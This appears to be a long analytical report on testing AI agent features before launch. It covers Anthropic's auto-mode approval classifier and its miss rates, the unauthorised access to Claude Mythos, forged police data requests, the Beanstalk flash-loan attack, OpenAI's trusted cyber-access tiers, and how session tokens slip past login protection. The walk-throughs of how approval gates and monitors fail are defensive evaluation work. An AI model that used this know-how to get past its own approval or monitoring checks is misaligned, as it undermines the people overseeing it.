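Showing the checker the results of earlier commands helped only when the limits were also stated. Those results can show who owns a file, for example, but that is useful only if the checker also has information about whether ownership matters. In a shared test of nine models, adding the results left misses at around 60% with the original requests, but cut them from 9% to 2% when the limits were stated.

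### Commands whose text hides their effects

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) published another comparison, *Shall We Approve?*, in October. They used 682 tasks in which a careless agent would leak, delete or weaken something. The share of tasks that ended in harm was 19.7% without an approval system and 14.8% in auto mode, but the share completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 44.0%. Neither the agent nor the classifier used Anthropic's models, so the result concerns the design of auto mode and not the product customers get. The run without approval also used different software to operate the agent, which may account for part of the differences.

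Their second benchmark contains 102 dangerous tasks, each with a harmless twin. The two versions have the same request and command and differ only in the program that the command starts. This is a good test for any gate, because a gate can't do well just by being strict or lenient. Auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 3.9% of the twins. Wu and colleagues then replaced its classifier with their own system, Caper, which first runs the command in a disposable copy of the workspace and shows the approver what changed. Caper reduced harm to 6.9% and blocked 2.0% of the twins.

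The benchmark favours Caper, because the same researchers built both and the tasks target the weakness that Caper addresses. It also contains no attacker who knows about the trial run and behaves well during it. But the result shows a limit that no change to the classifier's instructions would remove, because a model that sees only the text of a command can't tell the twins apart.

### Who chose the tests

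Anthropic paid for the human trial, the red team and the injection tests, and decided which measures to publish. In its August announcement, Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The announcement doesn't mention the April study, which measured something different. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) makes a related complaint, that developers' own tests cover a single agent on a closed set of cases.

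The held-out attacks protect against tuning the classifier to the test, but not against choosing a favourable test. The companies that Anthropic hired also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with it. Apollo, for example, invites other developers to commission similar campaigns. Still, outsiders couldn't have done most of this work, because only Anthropic has the records of real sessions. Anthropic could have reduced these doubts with little effort by publishing the number of attacks and distinct commands, and by publicly committing to its launch criteria beforehand.

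Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, responded the day after the announcement. He agreed that auto mode is better than constant prompts but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for independent confirmation of the injection results. On August 27, less than two weeks after the change took effect, he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time.

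*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later release made auto mode the starting mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for individuals and teams. The published figures apply only to Claude Code. Users of the other apps are less likely to be programmers and may judge technical commands even less accurately than the testers did, so the classifier could have a larger advantage there. But agents in those apps will also attempt different actions, and nobody has published a miss rate for them.

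## Checking how new privileges are issued, shared and borrowed

Auto mode's classifier evaluates an agent's actions, but it doesn't check whether the person giving the instructions is authorized to give them. A privilege that works as designed can still do harm if the wrong person uses it. In four incidents between 2004 and 2026, people obtained such a privilege in ways the designers could have tested before launch.

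### A shared privilege: Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic gave access to named partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations. It wanted defenders to be able to repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

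Anthropic confirmed only part of what followed. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or beyond that environment. CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), an April 28 bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, adds that Anthropic reported revoking the access and had no other access-control concerns.

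The Next Web and *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarise Bloomberg's reporting, which is the source for the other details. Members of a private online chat group reportedly gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic names its other models, helped by information leaked from a training-data company. Members showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and reportedly used the model regularly but not for attacks. They still had access when Bloomberg published its story on April 21.

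If this account is right, the restriction depended partly on outsiders not knowing an address, although knowing an address doesn't mean someone has permission to use the model. It also depended on everyone inside the vendor's environment being someone Anthropic would have approved for this model. The second point is an inference, since neither Anthropic nor the press has explained what the environment checked.

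The number of people with access matters too. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had it, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If each of n people independently has a chance p of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1%, the probability is about 5% for 50 people and 86% for 2,000. An operator that approves 50 organisations should therefore check how many people those approvals cover.

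Before launch, a team could have tested whether an ordinary contractor account could reach the model if its holder knew the address. The team would create such an account in each partner's environment, use it to request the model at its exact address, and check whether the server refused the request. The team should also measure how long it takes anyone to notice the attempt. Anthropic said it was investigating a report, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company learned of the access from outside.

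### A privilege issued on weak proof: emergency data requests

When police believe that someone's life is in danger, they can ask a technology company for a user's data without waiting for a court order. US law lets the company comply if it believes in good faith that the emergency is real. Skipping the court order saves time but removes the only outside check on the request. The company has to verify for itself that the request came from the police, and companies often relied mainly on the sender's email address.

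Criminals broke into police email accounts and used them to send companies forged requests for customer data. Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had answered such requests in 2021 with customers' home addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses. It also reported that criminals had used data from forged requests to harass people.

The security company Abnormal AI found working police and government accounts from the United States, Britain, Germany, India and Brazil on sale for as little as $40 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). TechRadar's *FBI.gov email accounts are being sold online* adds that some sellers offered bundles of several US government accounts. This research documents a market in accounts, not any particular false request, but it shows how little an attacker could pay to use the cheapest branch of the attack tree.

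The failed assumption was that anyone who controls a police mailbox is a police officer. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies. If one in 1,000 has a compromised mailbox, an impostor has 18 to choose from, however well the other agencies protect theirs. So the designers of an emergency channel should ask what a stranger could obtain with only one stolen mailbox.

The usual fix is to call the agency back on a number the company has found independently. This takes time that a real victim may not have. Releasing a little data immediately and the rest after the call can still be dangerous, because a home address may be all a stalker wants.

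A fair test therefore needs both false and genuine requests. If a police agency cooperates, testers can send false requests from a real agency mailbox and count how many succeed. They can also measure how long the callback delays genuine requests, including one made at three in the morning. A marketplace that lets its support staff raise an agent's limit in an emergency needs the same test.

### A borrowed privilege: Beanstalk

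Beanstalk was a stablecoin project on the Ethereum blockchain. It gave depositors votes in proportion to the money they put in, so that those with the most to lose would make the decisions. To allow urgent repairs, a proposal could take effect after only a day if two-thirds of the votes supported it.

In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal that would hand over a blockchain project's reserves. A day later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in flash loans. A flash loan is made and repaid within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay it, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender doesn't need collateral or any knowledge of the borrower. Within that one transaction, the attacker deposited the money to gain more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, took the reserves and repaid the loans. By common estimates, the project lost about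 $182 million and the attacker kept a little under $80 million.

The vote count was correct, and the attacker did hold the votes. But Beanstalk's designers had assumed that a large depositor has a lasting interest in the project, and the attacker's interest lasted only a few seconds. The waiting period didn't help because the attacker needed the votes only at the end of it.

Counting only votes that people held before the proposal appeared would have stopped this attack, since a flash loan can't last from one transaction to the next. A longer holding period adds protection mainly because nobody lends an anonymous stranger $1 billion for a month without security. The interest is a weaker obstacle, since borrowing $1 billion for 30 days at 10% a year costs about $8.2 million, far less than the attacker made.

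Before launch, testers can check whether someone could meet the condition for an instant and keep what it grants. The three-tier example fails this test even without a loan, because it has no demotion rule. Once an agent has its 200 tasks, it only needs to reach the required average for one afternoon to move up and stay there. Renting an account is closer to a loan. The owner of a Tier 3 account could let a stranger use it for one purchase, and the ratings would still describe the owner's work.

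The team can script an agent that meets each condition for a privilege only when it is checked, then see which privileges the agent still has an hour later. If a condition is meant to show a lasting interest, the rule should look at a period the agent could not have prepared for, or check again each time the agent uses the privilege.

### A dormant privilege: the Greek interception case

Telephone companies build interception functions into their networks so that police with a legal order can listen to a suspect's calls. *The Athens Affair* (2007), by the computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, reconstructs how intruders used this function to eavesdrop on the Greek government.

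The wiretapping system had two parts. One, inside the telephone exchange, copied calls. The other was a management program for entering each legal order and keeping a record of the taps. Vodafone Greece received the first part in a software upgrade from Ericsson in 2003, but didn't have the second. Its exchanges could therefore copy calls, but the company had no ordinary way to start a tap or see that one was running.

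In 2004, intruders installed hidden software that called the copying function directly. They could listen to more than 100 phones, including those of the prime minister and several ministers, until March 2005. Vodafone found out only because an update the intruders made to their software in January 2005 interfered with text message delivery. Ericsson looked into the fault and found the hidden program.

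The unused function, which everyone had assumed was harmless, was more dangerous than one in daily use because the staff had no reason to look at it and only a program they didn't have would have recorded its use. Before accepting the upgrade, Vodafone could have asked which powerful functions it contained that the company didn't need, and whether using one outside the normal controls would leave a trace.

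Tier schemes easily create dormant privileges. A developer may install the code for unreviewed payments in every agent and only hide the button from agents at Tier 1. A tester should call the payment function directly from a Tier 1 account, as the Mythos test tries the exact address. If the call works, the tier doesn't restrict payments. The safest repair is to leave the function out until somebody needs it. Failing that, the function itself should check the agent's tier and write to a log that the agent's software can't access.

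Vodafone removed the hidden software within days of learning about it, before investigators could trace the phones receiving the copied calls, and the intruders switched those phones off. An operator that discovers an abuse should be able to stop the harm, for example by holding payments, while keeping the evidence intact.

### OpenAI's tiers for cybersecurity work

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot that gives verified people more help with security work. A request to find flaws in a program may come from its owner or from an attacker. Filters strict enough to stop attackers had also hindered honest researchers, so OpenAI began to consider who was asking. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reports that by April the company was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

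There are now two tiers above the standard one, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table follows OpenAI's current help page. "Reduced" means that the model refuses fewer security requests, not that it refuses none.

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Secure coding, threat modelling | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research |
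| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Standard refusals | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard refusals | Standard refusals, with one exception | Reduced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
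| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, after separate approval |

A Blue user whose employer has Red approval can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models. The user's tier is still called Blue, so a tester who tried Blue only in an ordinary workspace would miss this exception and underestimate what the tier allows.

The step from Blue to Red matters most, because an attacker who wants help with an exploit has much more reason to target Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the August announcement of the two tiers, gives results on a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model at the time, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only under Red, completed 95.0%. Blue instead helps by removing automatic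 screening that had blocked ordinary defensive work.

For an individual, Blue requires a paid plan, stronger account protection, identity verification and a physical security key, a small device that confirms each login and holds a secret that can't be copied. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says verification includes a government ID and signals about the applicant's device. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, the stronger protection became compulsory from June 1 for individuals using the most permissive models. The deadline for physical keys was originally September 1, but OpenAI's help page now lists October 1 for existing users.

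Organisations go through a business check instead. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* also requires Red customers to enforce a single company-wide login. By default, API access to GPT-6 Cyber, the most restricted model, works only from approved network addresses.

### Which of the four failures the checks address

Weak proof of identity gets the most attention. An impostor with a stolen mailbox would still need an identity document and a physical key. But an ID doesn't show what the applicant intends, so someone with a real passport who plans to cause harm may still pass, much as Jia Tan earned trust at XZ Utils.

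The key also protects only the login. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, a report from the login-security company Okta, Kirk (2026) describes thieves who skip the login by copying the session token that keeps a user logged in. One batch of stolen data from 5,871 infected computers contained thousands of valid tokens for technology and AI services. Kirk doesn't mention trusted-access accounts, but the method doesn't depend on how carefully the service first verified the victim. A list of approved network addresses would help, but OpenAI requires one by default only for GPT-6 Cyber.

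To limit sharing, OpenAI ties each API key to one project, lets administrators choose which users get access, and forbids resale and use on behalf of customers. The ban on resale is mainly a contractual rule, so a test would have to show whether OpenAI notices when an approved company quietly passes on requests from outsiders.

The number of intermediaries is also growing. OpenAI has opened both tiers to Amazon's cloud customers, though they still need OpenAI's approval (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). A separate partner programme lets vetted security firms use the models to protect their clients (Axios, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged in April that it may see less of who is using the models and why when requests arrive through another company's platform. Outsiders reached Mythos through a similar arrangement.

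Borrowing is harder to prevent. Some of OpenAI's conditions apply continuously, unlike Beanstalk's. An individual who switches off the account protection or has no qualifying key left can lose approval and has to verify again. A key stops theft, but the approved person can still log in and let somebody else type.

OpenAI leaves Daybreak off after approval until an administrator enables it for particular users or projects. In the Codex app, the user must also switch it on. This limits accidents but does little against someone who controls an administrator's account. Some older permissions also remain. A few individuals have access to Red as exceptions, and customers who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber can use it through the API until February 1, 2027. A tester should start with those accounts, because their holders may have passed earlier and easier checks.

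### What OpenAI has published about failures

There is no known published test of whether these tiers keep impostors out, and no known public report of misuse by an approved account. OpenAI's completion rates measure how much the privilege is worth, not how hard it is to obtain. The lack of misuse reports is weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI is the party most likely to detect misuse and has no evident duty to disclose it.

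Testers could run a basic test with little effort by submitting 60 applications under false pretences, some with borrowed identities and others with real identities but invented jobs. If OpenAI refused all 60, the rule of three would put the success rate for such applications below about 5%. The same number of honest applications would show how often the checks turn away real defenders.

In August 2026, users reported in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that their Blue access had disappeared overnight. OpenAI later said that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It didn't say what the issue was, so it is unclear whether the faulty process had approved people it should have refused.

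Several users in the thread said that they followed the instructions but the new check rejected them. One reported that after a third rejection the site no longer let him start the check. These complaints are unverified and come from the people with the most reason to complain, but they fit OpenAI's stated rule that support staff can't override a verification result. The rule prevents an impostor from talking an employee into granting access, but it may also leave an honest user with nobody to turn to when the check is wrong.

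### A checklist for new privileges

The launch team can go through these questions separately for each privilege. A single Tier 3 grant may include a spending limit, access to customer files and the right to create sub-agents, and each can reach an agent that wasn't granted it in a different way.

| Stage | Question | Test before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Issuance | What is the least an applicant must have, and for how long? | Try to qualify with one stolen credential, then with ratings or funds that last only as long as the check. |
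| Delegation | Who can use the privilege without being on the operator's own list? | From a partner's ordinary account and from a sub-agent, call the privileged function by its exact name. |
| Transfer | Does the privilege survive a new owner or a new model? | Hand a test account to a colleague and replace its model. Both changes should trigger a review. |
| Recovery | Can someone regain the privilege with weaker proof than it took to earn it? | Ask support to restore a "lost" account. Then suspend an honest one by mistake and time its return. |
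| Expiry | Which privileges has nobody used lately, and when do they end? | Move the clock forward 90 days and list every right that still works, including exceptions and old versions. |
| Revocation | What can the holder still do after the decision to revoke? | Revoke in the middle of a task, at the operator and at every partner, and check that the evidence survives. |

For the three-tier example, the team has to write rules for expiry and revocation before it can test the last two rows.

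Recovery should keep thieves out without penalizing honest owners too heavily. OpenAI makes users who have lost their login methods wait 48 hours after entering a recovery key, which gives the real owner time to notice a thief. A marketplace could impose the same wait but let the agent work at Tier 1 in the meantime, so that an honest owner loses some speed but not two days of income.

OpenAI warns that changes to a project's access can take up to 15 minutes to take effect, so an agent may be able to keep spending after its access is revoked. A Tier 3 agent that can make a $100 purchase every minute could spend $1,500 in that time. The $500 cap on total unreviewed spending limits this to $500, provided the system checks the running total before each purchase rather than at the end of the day.

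## Deciding whether test results should stop a launch

Thorough testing almost always finds problems, and then somebody has to decide whether to launch anyway. The table compares three organisations that faced this decision.

| | Washington, D.C., 2010 | Switzerland, 2019 | Twitter, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New feature | Online return of ballots | Online voting with mathematical proof of an honest count | A verification badge for anyone who paid |
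| Time allowed | Four days of public testing, announced three days ahead | Four weeks of public testing, with the source code available 18 days earlier | Eight days between the staff's warning and the launch |
| Testers' access | The system itself and its source code | An exact copy and the source code | Inside knowledge of the plans, but no reported trial |
| Who could stop the launch | The election board | Swiss Post, the Federal Chancellery and the Federal Council | Elon Musk and his product managers |
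| What happened | The board dropped online return | Swiss Post withdrew its system, and online voting resumed four years later | Twitter launched on time and halted sign-ups the next day |

### Washington: control within 48 hours

The Washington, D.C., election board built a website for military and overseas voters to return their ballots in the November 2010 election. Before opening it, the board held a mock election and invited the public to attack the site. In *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System*, Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues (2012) describe how their University of Michigan team got in through a line of code with the wrong kind of quotation marks. The team took over the server within 48 hours, changed every vote and found out how nearly everyone had voted.

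The team also made the confirmation page play the university's fight song. Officials reacted only about 36 hours later, after somebody on a mailing list asked what the tune was. The officials' intrusion detection device couldn't read the encrypted traffic that carried the attack. A code review might have found the faulty line of code, but it wouldn't have shown how slowly the board would notice a break-in.

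The board dropped online ballot return and kept the rest of the service, so voters could still download a blank ballot and mail it back. It could do this quickly because the site already offered return by mail. Other launch teams can give themselves a similar option by making the riskiest part of a feature easy to leave out.

The schedule left officials almost no time to deal with a less obvious result. The board had planned to end the trial three days before real voting began, and officials needed several days just to work out what the attackers had changed. The test server also held a 937-page file of real voters' login details, which someone had apparently uploaded while trying out the site. The board couldn't have mailed voters new ones in time, so this mistake alone would have exposed the real election to fraud.

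### Switzerland: flaws outside the official test

Swiss Post's new voting system did well in its official test. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's final report on the test, *Vote électronique* (2019), 80 people submitted 173 reports. The company that ran the test accepted 16 of them, all minor. Nobody broke in, changed a vote or discovered how anyone had voted.

Around the same time, researchers reading the published source code found three critical flaws. The system was supposed to produce a mathematical proof that nobody had tampered with the votes. Haines, Lewis and colleagues showed in *How not to prove your election outcome* that mistakes in the cryptography would let someone alter the votes and still produce a proof that passed verification.

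The flaws didn't let anybody into the system, so they fell outside the scope of the official test. They still mattered because Swiss law required proofs that reveal tampering, and the government may authorise only systems that meet the legal requirements. The Chancellery announced on March 12, in *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019), that the new system didn't meet them.

At that point the Chancellery believed that the older system, which four cantons were using, was unaffected, but another of the flaws turned out to affect it. In *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019), Swiss Post announced that it would not provide its system for the vote on May 19. Swiss Post ruled out manipulation of earlier votes because the error would have produced invalid ballots that officials would have noticed at the count.

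In June 2019 the Swiss Federal Council shelved its plan to make online voting a regular option. Open Privacy, a Canadian organisation that one of the researchers belonged to, reports that the Council cited the flaws. In the summary in its *Media releases*, the Federal Chancellery instead cites a consultation in which most respondents thought the plan premature, so it is unclear how much the flaws contributed. Trials resumed in June 2023 under new legislation, after independent experts had examined the redesigned system. In their first reports, in April 2022, the experts still called for substantial further work.

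### Twitter: a warning without a veto

Until November 2022, Twitter gave its blue badge to governments, companies, celebrities and journalists whose identity it had checked. Elon Musk, who had just bought the company, decided to sell the badge. According to Platformer's *Elon only trusts Elon*, the trust and safety team circulated a seven-page list of risks on November 1. The highest category, "P0", included impersonation of world leaders, advertisers and election officials, and the risk that scammers would pay for the badge whenever they stood to gain more than it cost.

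Musk was then considering a price of $99 a year and later settled on $8 a month. The annual cost is about the same, but an impostor who needs the badge for one afternoon would pay $8 instead of $99.

Platformer's sources said that Musk, his lawyer and product director Esther Crawford heard the warning. Crawford reportedly sympathised but declined any change that would delay the launch. She didn't respond to Platformer's request for comment. The team did get some changes, including a separate "official" badge for certain prominent accounts.

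Impostors began buying badges as soon as the service launched on November 9. One posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Twitter took six hours to remove the post, and the real company paused its advertising. Fortune (2022) reported that the service was unavailable by November 11. A Washington Post reporter had also bought a badge for a fake account in Senator Markey's name, which Markey (2022) complained about in a letter to Musk. Twitter's staff could have run the same test before launch at almost no cost. A fake senator's account with a badge might have been harder to dismiss than a seven-page document, though Musk might have gone ahead anyway.

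The company, now called X, later resumed selling the badge. On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined it €120 million for three breaches of the EU's Digital Services Act. One was that the badge misled users (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). UKE, the Polish regulator, adds in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) that the badge didn't confirm who held the account and may have increased the risk of impersonation. The law doesn't require platforms to verify their users, but it bars them from falsely suggesting that they have.

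The Commission's concern closely matches the warning staff gave three years earlier. However, the fine also covers breaches unrelated to the badge, so the full amount can't be attributed to the hasty launch.

### Writing the criteria before the tests

Three cases can't show which difference between them mattered most. The Washington team had a demonstration that nobody could dismiss, while Twitter's staff had only a prediction. The Swiss researchers didn't break into anything either, but they could point to a written requirement that the system failed to meet. Twitter's staff had no comparable requirement, and their P0 label showed how serious a risk was without obliging anyone to act.

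Before a launch team sees any test results, it should write down which results would stop the launch. If it waits until afterwards, it will be tempted to choose criteria that the feature already meets.

One criterion is the acceptable loss. Suppose the operator in the three-tier example will accept a loss of $2,000 in the first month, caps each agent's total unreviewed spending at $500, and estimates that at most 5% of owners would abuse that allowance. The expected loss is at most 0.05 × $500 = $25 per agent, which would allow 80 agents. But owners talk to each other, and a loophole that works for one will probably work for all. If all 80 used it, the operator would lose $40,000. To keep the worst case within $2,000, the operator would have to start with at most four agents.

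In practice the operator can start near the lower number and add agents once it has shown that it can stop all spending quickly.

The criteria also need a severity scale that ties each level to a consequence:

| Severity | Example from the three-tier scheme | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | An owner can profit from an undeserved Tier 3 | No launch until a retest shows that the attack no longer pays |
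| High | A rival can get an honest agent suspended for a day | Launch to the first small group only, with no expansion before a repair |
| Medium | Spending continues for 15 minutes after revocation, but within the cap | Someone accepts the risk in writing and sets a date for the repair |
| Low | An error message reveals which rule blocked an action | Normal maintenance |

In Swiss Post's 2026 test, one flaw rated "high" could have made the voting server unavailable without affecting votes already cast. An outage of a few days early in the voting period would be a nuisance, but an outage on the last day could prevent people from voting.

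Whoever grades the findings shouldn't have a stake in the launch date. In the 2019 Swiss test, an outside company hired by the government sorted the reports and passed possible vulnerabilities to both Swiss Post and a government committee. Without such an arrangement, graders under pressure to launch on time can downgrade a critical finding to medium.

Someone also needs the authority to refuse a launch. The Swiss arrangement is strong because it requires approval by default. Swiss Federal Chancellery rules require each canton to hold a licence from the Federal Council and then get the Chancellery's authorisation for each vote. At Twitter the default was to launch, and worried employees had to persuade somebody to intervene. A company can copy the Swiss default by requiring a signature from a named person who doesn't report to the product's manager. The chief executive may still overrule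 a refusal, but should have to give the reasons in writing.

A person who is blamed for every incident but gets no credit for a useful product is likely to refuse launches too often. The operator can reduce this problem by giving that person an estimate of what is lost with each week of delay and by reviewing refusals as well as approvals. The written criteria also help, because a team that has met them can ask what else is missing.

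The launch schedule should leave time for repairs and a retest. If the first test, the repairs and the retest need two weeks each, the team can't responsibly announce a launch date that falls less than six weeks after testing starts. The retest should cover the whole feature, because a repair to the promotion rule can break the demotion rule.

Finally, the team should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the feature. Suppose 50 agents are at Tier 3, and each has a 1% chance per week of an innocent failure that looks like abuse. If the operator suspends the tier after two suspicious cases in a week, it will do so by mistake about once every 11 weeks. Waiting for three cases reduces that to about once every 17 months, but gives a real attacker one more theft. The extra theft is probably worth accepting with a $500 cap, but may not be with the original $5,000 limit.

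### Choosing who attacks the feature

Private red teams, public trials and bug bounties tend to find different things. The arrangements vary, but they usually look like this:

| | Private red team | Public trial | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Can include internal code, logs and staff | A working copy, sometimes with the code | The product or published code, often permanently |
| Payment | For time, whatever the result | Often only publicity, sometimes prizes | Only for confirmed findings |
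| Who takes part | People the operator chooses | Anyone who hears about it in time | Anyone who thinks the reward is worth the effort |
| Disclosure | The operator usually controls it by contract | A dramatic result is hard to hide | The terms may delay or restrict publication |

The main advantage of a private team is deep access. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR reported that two researchers with deep access found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own agents. The disadvantage, as with the tests of auto mode, is that the operator controls who tests and what the public learns.

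A public trial gives up some of that control and may still attract few testers. The logs in Washington showed only a handful of simple attempts by anyone other than the Michigan team. Wolchok and colleagues suspect that the short notice and unclear legal protection kept people away. If the Michigan team hadn't taken part, the board might have mistaken an almost unattended trial for a success. In *Hacking Trial Breaks D.C. Internet Voting System*, Schneier worried that people would read meaning into a contest in which nobody broke in.

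Switzerland offered testers immunity if they followed the rules, and more than 3,000 people registered. The rules excluded attacks on the cantons' systems, the printers of voting papers and voters' devices, as well as any attempt to trick people. Participants could earn up to 50,000 francs from a budget of 150,000, but the final payout was 2,000 francs, or about 12 francs per report. Open Privacy received 2,500 francs as its share of a separate bounty for the source-code flaws, which was more than the official test's total payout.

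A bounty has to attract people who expect to find nothing most of the time. If a skilled tester values 40 hours of work at $2,000 and sees a 5% chance of finding a critical flaw, the reward would have to be $40,000 for the tester to break even on average. Many people will try for less because they enjoy the work or want recognition, but an operator that offers $500 and receives no reports hasn't learned much. A $500 reward also won't persuade a dishonest finder to report a flaw they could use to take $5,000, perhaps repeatedly.

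Disclosure terms can drive away the best testers. In the *Electronic Voting Solution Source Code Access Agreement*, Swiss Post invited people to examine its code but called it proprietary. Critics objected that the terms restricted publishing findings, and the Chancellery asked Swiss Post to revise them. The most important findings came from researchers outside the official arrangement who, Open Privacy notes, never agreed to non-disclosure terms. A fairer rule would give the operator a fixed period for repairs, then let researchers publish even if the repairs are unfinished.

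Switzerland has since widened its testing. The Swiss Federal Chancellery commissions separate examinations of the cryptography, the software, the operations and resistance to intrusion, and the law requires a permanent bug bounty. Swiss Post's spokesman Dauner (2026) explained in *Ensuring greater security* that, for the 2026 public test, Swiss Post also switched off some of the network protection for testers who had registered in advance. This makes the test less realistic but lets testers spend their time on the voting system instead of on getting past the network protection.

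Dauner (2026) reports in *Hacker test passed* that 20 selected testers received this deeper access. Swiss Post confirmed six findings, none critical, and paid about 38,000 francs. The year before, it had confirmed one and paid 500 francs, according to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026). The deeper access may explain the increase, but the number of internet addresses taking part also doubled, and Swiss Post hasn't said which testers found what.

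For the three-tier example, it would make sense to start with a private team, because it can read the promotion code and try the expensive attacks, and then offer a bounty. The bounty should pay for any profitable way to reach Tier 3 without deserving it, even if every step follows the rules. If it covered only break-ins, someone who noticed the 200 tiny orders couldn't claim it.

### Launch early or wait?

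Some facts emerge only in use, such as how many owners will be dishonest or how often tired staff will approve bad work. Delay also harms people who would benefit from the feature. Swiss citizens abroad lost online voting for years, and one told Swissinfo that postal voting can be slow, depending on where you live. If the existing arrangement is unsafe, waiting also prolongs that danger.

The case for waiting is strongest when the launch puts other people at risk. Eli Lilly hadn't agreed to Twitter's experiment and couldn't limit its exposure. Wolchok and colleagues make a related point by comparing online voting with online banking. Bank records let customers spot a false payment, and the bank can often reverse it or absorb the loss. An election office can't keep such detailed records without revealing how people voted, so it may not notice a false vote or be able to correct it.

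Harm from a Tier 3 spending limit can be reversed if the operator covers the losses. If Tier 3 also gave agents access to customers' private files, the harm from a stranger reading them could not be reversed. The operator could reasonably launch the spending limit early and withhold access to the files.

Where losses are mostly financial, a rough calculation helps. Suppose 30 agents are ready for Tier 3, and promoting them would save $100 each per week in reviews, so a week's delay costs $3,000. Suppose there is also a 20% chance of an undiscovered loophole that every owner would use, and another week of testing would find it half the time. The extra week then prevents an average loss of

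0.2 × 0.5 × 30 × $5,000 = $15,000,

and the operator should wait. With unreviewed spending capped at $500 in total, the same week prevents a loss of only $1,500, and the operator should launch, unless the cap also removes more than half of the savings. The probabilities are guesses, of course. But people who disagree about a launch can at least find out whether they disagree about the chance of a loophole or about what it would cost.

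### What a staged rollout limits

A staged rollout starts with a few users or a low limit and expands after each stage goes well. The Swiss online voting licences work this way, covering only part of the electorate. In March 2026, officials in the canton of Basel City found that they couldn't decrypt 2,048 online votes. Swissinfo (2026) reported that about 10,300 citizens abroad and a small number of voters with disabilities were eligible to vote online there. The missing votes didn't change any result, but the same failure across the whole country could easily have decided a close vote.

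Swissinfo later explained that the cause was a problem with the USB sticks that unlocked the electronic ballot box, unrelated to Swiss Post's system. The fault was in the canton's own procedures, a type of problem the 2019 public test had excluded. The independent examinations do cover operations in the cantons, but they didn't prevent it. The limited rollout therefore limited the damage from a failure that years of testing had missed, although 2,048 people's votes still weren't counted.

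A staged launch is less useful against deliberate attackers. If one owner in 100 is an attacker, there is a 90% chance that the first ten owners include none. Even an attacker who gets in may wait for the limit to rise. A first stage without incidents can show that honest agents do well and that the staff can keep up, but the operator has to put its own testers among the first users to learn about attacks. The results also depend on who joins early. The first users of Anthropic's auto mode, for example, had all chosen it.

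### Privileges that are hard to take back

A staged rollout depends on the operator being able to go back a stage. Twitter stopped selling badges within a day, but that didn't remove badges from people who already had them. The trust and safety team had warned that the company might have to remove badges from many of the 400,000 accounts that already had one, and that it had no automated way to do so. Removing all of them by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 13,000 hours. The team also warned that prominent users might leave if they lost the protections that came with the old badge.

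Some effects outlast the privilege itself. Anthropic could revoke the outsiders' access to Claude Mythos Preview but not whatever they had learned from it.

Authorisation is easier to withdraw if it expires. After the Basel failure, the canton suspended its trials until the end of 2026. The Chancellery authorised the three other cantons with online voting for the June vote only after they had reviewed their procedures and taken extra precautions. Their authorisation for the previous vote had already ended, so the government didn't have to revoke it.

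An operator could grant Tier 3 for 30 days at a time and require a new decision for each renewal. Honest owners would be less certain of keeping it, and renewals can become a formality unless the operator plants a few agents that should fail.

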